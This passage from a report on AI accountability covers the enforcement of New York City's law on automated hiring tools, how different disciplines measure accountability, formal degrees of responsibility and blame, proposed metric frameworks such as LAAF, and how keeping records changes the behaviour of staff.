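| The employer uses no such tool | No |
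| It uses one but has not heard of the law | Yes, if the law covers the tool |
| It has decided that the law does not cover its tool | Only if it is mistaken |
| It is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it is already using the tool |
| It has an audit but has chosen not to publish it | Yes |
| It sends the notice by email or post | No, as far as the notice is concerned |
| It has published the documents somewhere hard to find | Probably, since the summary must be conspicuous |

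Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them, and some may well have been right. One employer had stopped using its tools for New York jobs to comply with the law, so its lack of a notice was a sign that the law had worked.

The published audits are probably not typical. Only nine of their 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a companion study believed that many tools on the market fall below that level. Some of these auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then kept it private. Employers have a reason to do so, because a bad result could help somebody sue for discrimination, while the city's fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation.

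A later and wider search found more audits. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) collected 116 published by early November 2024, covering about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. But the city had no central collection of audits, and some employers replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address. Many audits also lacked data on some applicants' race or sex, and Gerchick and colleagues calculated that including these applicants could often have pushed a ratio below 0.8.

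A central register would make the audits easier to find. To make compliance measurable, it would also have to include employers that consider themselves exempt. If each of these employers had to file a short statement of which tools it uses and why it believes the law does not cover them, researchers would have a denominator for the compliance rate and the city could check the reasons.

### Who enforces the law

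Job seekers cannot sue under Local Law 144. They can complain to the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, whose page *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* invites reports of employers that used a tool without an audit or a notice. But a candidate who received no notice may not know that the employer used a tool.

In June 2025 the department's commissioner at the time told the City Council that the department had not received a significant number of complaints. She also said that it was not expert in AI, had received no new resources for the law and took an "education-first approach" (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*).

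Six months later, an audit by the New York State Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and offered another explanation for the lack of complaints. Auditors had called the city's 311 hotline with questions about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. These were not confirmed breaches, but differences of opinion can't explain so large a gap.

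The department accepted most of the recommendations. It agreed to route complaints properly, train its staff, write down its procedures and, where appropriate, interview employers and watch demonstrations of their tools. The interviews and demonstrations could matter most, because they would let an inspector learn how much weight an employer gives to a score.

The department has also had a new commissioner, Sam Levine, since January 2026. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that it has a larger budget, more staff, a new research division and an early focus on areas that include algorithmic decisions. Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). A bill introduced in May would create an AI oversight office within the department, with an online complaint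 portal. Hoodline (2026) describes the bill as a response to gaps in enforcing the hiring law.

More capacity has not necessarily meant more enforcement of Local Law 144. The early cases listed in Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) concern matters such as delivery workers' pay and illegal job-placement fees, and none involves a hiring algorithm. The number of fines would be a weak measure of progress, since the department could raise it by fining companies only for missing web pages. The Comptroller could instead repeat the test calls and the second check of companies to see whether more calls get through and whether the department now finds the problems that the auditors find.

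## Why disciplines measure different things, and the proposals for common metrics

Three groups judged New York's hiring law by different counts. Academic researchers counted published audits, the city's department pointed to the small number of complaints, and the state's auditors counted the phone calls that never reached the department. Each group had a different idea of what the law was supposed to produce, so more careful counting would not have reconciled them. Similar disagreements recur throughout the research on accountability and explain much of the difficulty in agreeing on common metrics.

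### Six disciplines and one refusal

Suppose the lender wrongly refuses an applicant, and researchers from six disciplines study the case. The table is simplified, since many researchers' work fits more than one row.

| Discipline | What accountability mainly means | What they might count at the lender | What they might miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public administration | An actor answers to a forum | Questions the supervisor asked, orders it issued | Why the software produced the draft |
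| Law | Someone has a duty that others can enforce | Breaches, late notices, fines | Whether compliance reduces errors |
| Computer science | The system leaves evidence of what it did | Log entries, model versions, confidence scores | Whether anyone reads the evidence |
| Human factors | A person can notice an error and stop it | Detection rate, false overrides, review time | Who set the officers' workload |
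| Information systems | People expect to justify themselves, and act accordingly | Officers' attitudes and choices | Whether any forum ever calls on them |
| Auditing | An organisation can prove that it meets set criteria | Controls tested, findings, confirmed fixes | Whether the criteria are any good |

*Unraveling the Nuances of AI Accountability* (Nguyen, Lins and colleagues, 2024), a review from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, draws the contrast between law, computer science and information systems (the study of how people and organisations use computers), and its examples show how much their measures can differ. In computer science, one toolbox judges a system's accountability partly by "data density", meaning how much training data resembles the current case, which serves as a proxy for the model's confidence. A high figure might reassure the lender's engineers, but the applicant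 could still have nobody to complain to.

An information systems experiment summarised in the same review put people under pressure to account for their choices while working with AI partners. Participants shared more resources with the AI and took longer to decide, but they did worse with a better-performing AI partner. If the lender's review times rose after a new reporting rule, an auditor would probably record an improvement. On this evidence, the decisions could have become worse, so the auditor should check them too.

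Researchers also disagree about who can be accountable. Some consider the algorithm itself a candidate because it directly causes the harm. Nguyen, Lins and colleagues point out that algorithms have no legal personality, so responsibility currently falls on the people and organisations behind them. A measure that scored "the AI's accountability" would leave a loan applicant with nobody to question.

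### What the literature reviews found

*What to account for when accounting for algorithms* (Wieringa, 2020) reviewed 242 English-language articles published from 2008 to 2018. It used Bovens's definition of accountability to sort their arguments by actor, forum, the relationship between the two, the content and criteria of the account, and the consequences. The review warned of miscommunication between disciplines and gave researchers a shared outline, although it could not cover the language models that came later.

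Nguyen, Lins and colleagues searched five databases in July 2023 and kept 67 articles from the 880 records they found. They drew six themes and 13 narrower dimensions from these articles. Their counts show which parts of the relationship researchers write about.

| Theme | Question it answers | Articles, out of 67 |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | Who is accountable? | 51 (76%) |
| Criteria | By what laws or standards? | 41 (61%) |
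| Trigger | What sets the process off? | 36 (54%) |
| Forum | To whom? | 27 (40%) |
| Sanctions | With what punishment or redress? | 24 (36%) |
| Situation | At what stage of the system's life? | 19 (28%) |

Three-quarters of the articles discuss who should answer, but well under half discuss the forum, meaning who asks the questions. A single relevant passage was enough to include an article, so the counts measure attention rather than quality. Even so, it would be hard to build a good measure of the forum from articles that so often leave it out. Nguyen, Lins and colleagues also cite an earlier review in which almost half the papers used "accountability" without defining it.

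A second review with Karlsruhe authors, Bartsch, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *The Present and Future of Accountability for AI Systems*, used software to analyse 5,809 publications. Of these, 684 belonged to information systems and 5,125 to other fields. The review traced which disciplines cite each other:

- Information systems papers took only 9% of their references from their own field and 25% from computer science.
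- Politics papers took 13% of their references from computer science.
- Computer science papers took 2% of theirs from politics.

People who design logs are less likely to read about parliaments and ombudsmen than people who study those institutions are to read about logs. That may be one reason why so many logging tools record the model version but not who is entitled to see the record.

Bartsch and colleagues also compared the words that appear in similar contexts to "accountability" in different fields. In information systems, these words concerned AI's potential and protecting users, while in other fields they concerned regulation, system properties and risk. Their review concludes that information systems researchers treat accountability as a virtue, an attitude that leads people to behave well before anyone questions them, while other researchers treat it as a mechanism for questioning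 and sanctioning people.

The distinction between accountability as a virtue and as a mechanism is useful even if it does not divide the disciplines so neatly. Suppose 90% of the lender's officers say in a survey that they feel answerable for their decisions, but no applicant has ever had a refusal reversed. The lender would do well on the virtue and badly on the mechanism. If a supervisor asked about the mechanism, a manager who quoted the survey would not be answering the question.

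The review's evidence for the divide is weaker than its sample size suggests. Its search accepted any paper that combined an AI term with a word beginning "responsive", which would include a study that used machine learning to predict a tumour's responsiveness to treatment. Bartsch and colleagues checked 300 randomly chosen publications and judged them relevant, but their map of the other fields contains a large cluster of terms such as "gene", "tumor" and "breast cancer", so medicine's share of the citations is probably inflated. The "information systems" group also has clusters on image recognition and connected devices, so it may include much engineering research that has little to do with people's attitudes.

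### A formula for responsibility

Some computer scientists have tried to replace the argument over words with a calculation. *Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) defines how responsible one action is for one outcome, starting with the example of an election. If a candidate wins by 6 votes to 5, each supporter could have changed the result by voting the other way. If the candidate wins 11–0, no supporter could have done so alone, yet it seems wrong to say that nobody caused the victory.

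Their solution is to ask how many other things would have to change before the action became decisive:

Degree of responsibility = 1 ÷ (k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of such changes. In the 6–5 election, k is 0 and each supporter's degree is 1. In the 11–0 election, five other supporters must switch before one vote can decide the result, so k is 5 and the degree is 1/6. Anyone whose action was not a cause has a degree of 0.

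Suppose five members of the lender's AI committee vote on lowering the support threshold to 0.70, and the proposal passes.

| Vote | Other votes that must switch first | Degree for each supporter | Degree for each opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4–1 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 5–0 | 2 | 1/3 | No opponents |

The formula matches the intuition that each person is less responsible when more people are involved. But it would be a poor target, because a member could lower her own score by persuading a doubtful colleague to vote with her.

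The degree of responsibility depends on the decision rule as well as the number of people. If two officers must both sign before a wrong refusal goes out, each has a degree of 1, because either could have stopped it. If one signature is enough and both sign, each has a degree of 1/2. Adding a second reviewer with a real veto therefore does not reduce the first reviewer's responsibility, which is a useful answer to an officer who says that somebody else was supposed to check.

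Degree of responsibility takes the facts as known. Chockler and Halpern use a separate measure, degree of blame, to account for what people knew when they acted. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) defines it as the expected degree of responsibility across the situations the person thought possible. In Chockler and Halpern's example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and only one rifle has live bullets, but nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others 0, while each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

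The same calculation works for a loan officer who signs drafts unread. In the lender's test of its output check, 35 of the 150 flagged drafts were wrong, compared with 15 of the 850 others. If she knows these rates and would have corrected any error she read, her degree of blame is about 0.23 for signing a flagged draft and 0.02 for signing an unflagged one. Chockler and Halpern add that blame may be based on what someone should have known, in which case an officer could not lower hers by ignoring the flags.

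These numbers need not add up to 1, so they do not divide responsibility into shares. A wrong refusal might have been avoided if the model had drafted correctly, if the output check had caught the error or if the officer had read the file. If any one of these would have been enough, each would have a degree of 1, and the total would be 3. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), a later paper on the same approach, notes that the degree does not behave like a probability even though it lies between 0 and 1. A court could not use the degree directly to split damages.

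The answer also depends on the causal model, meaning the analyst's list of relevant facts and how they affect each other. Chockler and Halpern illustrate this with two children who throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. Both children are causes in a model that records only who threw, but Suzy is the only cause in a more detailed model that records whose rock hit. At the lender, an analyst who left the monthly target out of the model would find that the manager who set it had no responsibility.

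Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility concerns a single outcome, while Douer and Meyer's measure gives a reviewer's average influence over many decisions. Degree of responsibility therefore suits an investigation better than a monthly report. By design, it leaves out a person's intentions and the alternatives they had, which Chockler and Halpern accept are necessary for moral judgement. Investigators can use it to state exactly what they disagree about, but not to decide whether the officer behaved badly.

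### The LAAF review

Chaturvedi and colleagues tried to combine the technical and governance research in one framework. In March 2026 they searched five databases for peer-reviewed work published since January 2022 on accountability in language-model applications. They found 4,512 records, removed duplicates and screened the rest in four steps, which left 122 studies. They separately analysed 12 laws, standards and other official documents.

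Only 28 of the 122 studies were empirical case studies. Another 39 were conceptual papers or surveys, 33 described technical mechanisms and 22 dealt with regulation or governance. On the review's own scale of rigour, reproducibility and conceptual contribution, 28 studies scored high and 71 scored medium. The other 23 counted as purely conceptual.

The review sorts the mechanisms into four layers by their distance from the model, and proposes indicators for each.

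| Layer | Who answers for it | Proposed indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Model and provenance | Model provider, anyone who fine-tunes the model | Completeness of disclosures about the model and its training |
| Application logic | Application developer, deployer | Share of outputs with citations and a statement of uncertainty |
| Human oversight | Deployer, the professional who reviews | Override rate, review time, reasons for the type of review chosen |
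| Governance and redress | Deployer | Share of incidents closed, audit cycles completed |

Every layer must meet three requirements: decisions can be reconstructed, a named person answers for each task, and monitoring continues after launch. The boundary between the first two layers is the weakest because a deployer cannot give orders to the model provider. The deployer can choose another model, negotiate a contract or rely on the provider's legal duties.

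Chaturvedi and colleagues report four gaps in the research:

- **Unspecified oversight.** Papers call for a "human in the loop" without specifying what the person reviews, when, with what information and with what authority.
- **No shared metrics.** The review lists eight public benchmarks and similar resources, and all of them concern a model's outputs or security. None measures whether oversight, governance or enforcement works.
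- **Disconnected disciplines.** Technical and governance researchers seldom build on each other's work.
- **Little testing.** Few studies examine whether oversight stops harmful outputs or whether incident response leads to lasting change.

They also found that enforcement and redress received the least attention of any part of accountability. Nguyen, Lins and colleagues, whose sample covered AI in general and ended in 2023, had found sanctions in only about a third of their articles. Because the two findings agree, the neglect is less likely to be a product of how one search was done.

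The proposed indicators do little to close the second gap. Most are existence measures or raw rates, and both the override rate and the closure rate gave a misleading picture of the lender. The review contains better questions elsewhere: whether someone can reconstruct a decision from end to end, whether reviewers meaningfully alter outputs, and whether incidents lead to recorded changes in the system. It states that no instrument exists for these, which seems too pessimistic. Experiments with planted errors already measure whether reviewers correct wrong outputs, although researchers have not agreed on a standard version.

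The review's search probably contributed to the impression that shared metrics are missing. It excluded work on systems that came before language models, and it required a term for a sector such as healthcare or finance. Much of the research on how people supervise machines is older or isn't specific to a sector. The review can show that shared metrics are missing from recent writing on language models, but a lender might find a suitable measure in research on pilots or radiologists.

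The review claims that mechanisms become steadily less mature with distance from the model, while the law becomes more specific. Its own ratings don't quite support the claim about maturity. Watermarking and records of individual outputs, both close to the model, get the lowest rating, "emerging", while human oversight and governance get "medium". The claim about the law holds for incident reports, which have firm deadlines under the AI Act, but hardly for human oversight, where the Act mostly sets aims.

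The comparison with other frameworks deserves even more caution. Chaturvedi and colleagues scored LAAF and 14 existing instruments on seven criteria drawn from their own findings. LAAF met all seven, and the next best instrument met three. LAAF was designed to fill the same gaps that the criteria test for, so a high score is to be expected. One person did the scoring, which the review lists as a limitation.

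Nobody has tested LAAF in a working organisation, and Chaturvedi and colleagues do not claim that it is effective. The framework also assumes that a person sees each output before anyone acts on it, so it does not yet cover autonomous agents. They do state what would prove them wrong, which is rare for a governance framework. They would count it as a failure if an organisation had every record and role in place but the applicant objected to the decision rule itself. The lender's six-month employment rule could easily become such a case.

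### Catalogues of metrics

An earlier attempt at common metrics, the 2023 catalogue by Xia and colleagues, started from practical questions for managers. It drew on 40 academic studies and 24 other documents, such as government frameworks. Its three criteria are responsibility, auditability and redressability. These are divided into five sub-criteria and 11 "process metrics", each about something an organisation should do, such as assigning clear roles.

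The catalogue links these processes to resource metrics, which cover the tools and frameworks that staff need, and product metrics, which cover what the processes produce. For the assignment of roles, an assessor might look for a standard way of allocating them and a finished list of names. This is more demanding than asking a manager whether roles are clear, because the assessor can ask to see both.

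Xia and colleagues present the mostly yes-or-no answers as a first step. If the lender answered yes to 10 of the 11 questions, it would score 91%, whether it lacked a training course or any means of redress.

Two assessors can agree very often by chance on yes-or-no questions. If each answers yes at random 90% of the time, they will agree on 82% of the questions (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A fair test would give two assessors the same evidence from, say, 20 organisations, including some with obvious failures, and report how far their agreement exceeded chance. With 11 questions per organisation, the test would produce 220 pairs of answers, and the questions with the most disagreement would need rewriting first.

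Xia and colleagues also compared their catalogue with four other sets of metrics as they stood in 2023. They found that only one, Singapore's AI Verify, covered accountability. AI Verify combines checks of an organisation's processes with technical tests against 12 principles. The other three were NIST's work on metrics, the Foundation Model Transparency Index and the catalogue of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries. They found that the OECD's catalogue concentrated on technical requirements for models.

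A more recent proposal would make the metrics readable by software. Wasi and colleagues want AI systems to carry a "nutrition label", a structured file that a buyer's or regulator's computer can check and compare. It would have to report:

- at least one overall measure of fairness and one for subgroups
- energy use on a specified task and hardware
- a summary of where the data came from, with geographic scope and licences

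The label would make some comparisons much easier. But a supplier could choose its fairness measures, because no definition of fairness is correct for every use. If one supplier reported the difference in approval rates between men and women and another reported the difference in error rates, both labels would be valid, but the lender still could not tell which system was fairer.

The three headings also describe the product and its supply chain. They don't cover whether officers catch errors or applicants win appeals, because those depend on the lender. Such a label would be a good source for LAAF's first layer, but a system with an excellent label could still have nobody accountable for its decisions.

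### Whether one score is possible

A single accountability score is easy to calculate and appeals to busy boards and journalists, but the choice of formula can decide who looks better. Suppose an assessor scores two lenders from 0 to 1 on provenance, logs, human review and redress. Lender A is strong on the first three but almost never corrects a wrong refusal. Lender B is mediocre on all four.

| | Lender A | Lender B |
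|---|---|---|
| Provenance | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Logs | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Human review | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Redress | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| **Mean** | **0.71** | **0.60** |
| **Geometric mean** | **0.53** | **0.60** |
| **Minimum** | **0.10** | **0.60** |

The mean ranks Lender A first because its high scores offset a low one, as with the maturity levels. The geometric mean, which multiplies the four scores and takes the fourth root, penalises uneven scores and puts Lender B ahead. The minimum is just the lowest score.

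The choice of formula also affects what managers would prioritize. Lender A could raise provenance from 0.95 to 1, or redress from 0.10 to 0.15. Under the mean, either change adds 0.0125, so a manager would pick the cheaper one, probably the provenance paperwork. Under the geometric mean, improving provenance raises the result from 0.527 to 0.533, while improving redress raises it to 0.583. Under the minimum, only improving redress raises the result.

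The geometric mean is usually the best of the three if a weakness in one area undermines the others, as when a perfect log leads to no correction. But a single zero makes the whole result zero, however good the other scores are. The minimum is easy to understand, but it would give Lender A the same score if all four of its figures fell to 0.10. It also depends heavily on whichever score is measured least reliably.

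The choice of weights is a further problem because no statistical test can settle it. If redress counts for 10% of a weighted mean and the other three share the rest equally, Lender A scores about 0.84. If redress counts for 40%, Lender A scores 0.59 and falls just behind Lender B.

More fundamentally, the four figures measure different kinds of thing. The 0.90 for logs might be the share of decisions an assessor could rebuild, and the 0.10 for redress the share of wrongly refused applicants whose refusal the lender reversed. There is no established way to decide how many extra log entries make up for one person wrongly refused a loan. Publishing all four figures separately avoids having to make that comparison. If a supervisor needs a single verdict, it could set a minimum for each figure, and Lender A would then fail on redress however good its records were. The minimums would still be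 policy choices, but everyone could see them.

### Common metrics or local ones

The argument for common metrics is strongest where someone has to compare results or enforce rules. A supervisor with 200 lenders can learn little from their measures if each lender devises its own, and each has an incentive to choose one that makes it look good. Common definitions also help small firms that sell in several countries and would otherwise have to prepare the same evidence in several forms. Wasi and colleagues point to the software bill of materials, which spread in the United States without a treaty because an executive order and government purchasing rules required it.

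One objection to common metrics is that the same number can mean different things in different places. Suppose a supervisor required every lender's officers to override at least 5% of recommendations. A lender with a very good system might have only 100 wrong recommendations in 10,000. To reach 500 overrides, its officers would have to change at least 400 correct recommendations.

Different forums also have good reasons to ask different things. *Hey SyRI, tell me about algorithmic accountability*, a case study of a Dutch government system for detecting welfare fraud, found that forums asked the government different kinds of questions, from different positions of power. It also found that accountability depended mainly on politicians being alert before the system went into use. When they were not, others found it very difficult to correct problems later. A scorecard covering only one forum's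 questions would have hidden this dependence.

Wasi and colleagues support common standards but warn that large companies can capture them, for instance by tying them to their own tools or making compliance too expensive for smaller rivals. They recommend open, modular standards with free reference software. The lender might welcome a common format for provenance but object if its model provider offered the only affordable way to produce it.

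Much of this conflict disappears if everyone uses the same definition but the threshold varies by setting. Everyone could calculate the detection rate in the same way and report how they established which recommendations were wrong. A hospital could then require a detection rate of 95%, while a shop's product recommendations need no reviewer. Wasi and colleagues propose a similar division, in which the law sets what is acceptable and the standard specifies how to report it.

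Even a common definition would not make every comparison fair. If one lender plants obvious errors and another plants subtle ones, their detection rates will differ even if their officers are equally good at finding errors. A supervisor could address this by giving every lender the same test files and changing them often enough that nobody learned the answers. This would work for lenders with similar products, but it would be hard to write one set of files for lenders, hospitals and border agencies.

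### How records change the work they record

Any metric, common or local, needs records, and keeping records can change the behaviour they describe. In *Accountability Capture*, Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025) study this effect using a 1990s theory by the computing scholar Philip Agre. Agre argued that people reorganise work into units a computer can track before the computer records it. He described five phases, shown here with an invented example in which the lender starts to record why its officers reject drafts.

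| Phase | What happens | At the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis | Someone divides the activity into basic units | A consultant decides that a rejection consists of an outcome and a reason |
| Articulation | They set out how the units fit together | The officer must choose one of eight reasons |
| Imposition | People have to work that way | The software will not close a file without a reason |
| Instrumentation | The organisation collects the data, and people adapt | Officers learn which reasons lead to questions |
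| Elaboration | The organisation analyses and reuses the records | Managers rank officers by their reasons and change the list |

An officer whose justified doubt fits none of the eight reasons might pick the nearest one, or approve the draft to avoid the problem. The lender's statistics would then show few rejections for unusual reasons, and a manager could easily conclude that unusual problems were rare.

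Chappidi and colleagues surveyed 100 professionals in 21 countries who worked with or managed algorithmic systems. Most (87%) said their organisation automatically recorded information about its system. Their other answers suggest that records often change behaviour, mostly in ways respondents liked.

| Response | Respondents, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Record-keeping changed the organisation | 58 (50 of them called the changes positive) |
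| Employees changed their behaviour | 22 |
| Employees tried to resist or evade it | 23 |
| Records served to monitor or improve staff performance | 47 |
| The organisation must record things it would prefer not to | 16 |
| The organisation had found problems in its records | 16 |

Some respondents described colleagues who took documentation more seriously or entered customers' details more carefully. Others described people who became less active or felt watched, and one mentioned an "Orwellian feeling". One respondent had seen people change information in bulk to meet their performance targets, then change it back after the audit, which is worrying for anyone who relies on audits.

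The survey shows that these things happen but not how often. The 23 respondents reported that some employees had resisted, which doesn't mean that 23% of employees resisted. Chappidi and colleagues recruited respondents through an online platform, most had no more than five years' experience, and nobody checked their accounts against records. The survey also covered record-keeping in general. Only 31% said their organisation kept records for legal or regulatory compliance, while 74% cited monitoring or improving the system's performance. Rules with heavy fines could lead to more care, more evasion or both.

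Attempts to stop evasion can lead to more evasion. Chappidi and colleagues describe employees who responded to office-attendance rules by "coffee badging", or swiping in and leaving soon afterwards. Amazon then counted only visits of at least two hours, which required it to track when people left as well. The lender could get into the same cycle if it set a minimum review time. Officers would leave files open for longer, and managers would start to record mouse movements. The lender would then have more information about how officers used their mice than about their judgement.

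Chappidi and colleagues suggest limiting the use of accountability records to monitor staff, and regularly checking that the recorded categories still describe the work. For the lender, this could mean letting officers write reasons in their own words and withholding individual review times from the people who decide bonuses. The lender would lose some information about slow or careless officers, but the recorded times would be more likely to reflect how long officers take to read a file.

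If the lender keeps every earlier version of its records, an assessor can also count the edits made in the weeks before and after an audit. Suppose officers altered 40 review records in the week before an audit and restored 38 of them the week after. Each edit might have an innocent explanation, but the pattern would justify drawing the next sample from an unannounced month.
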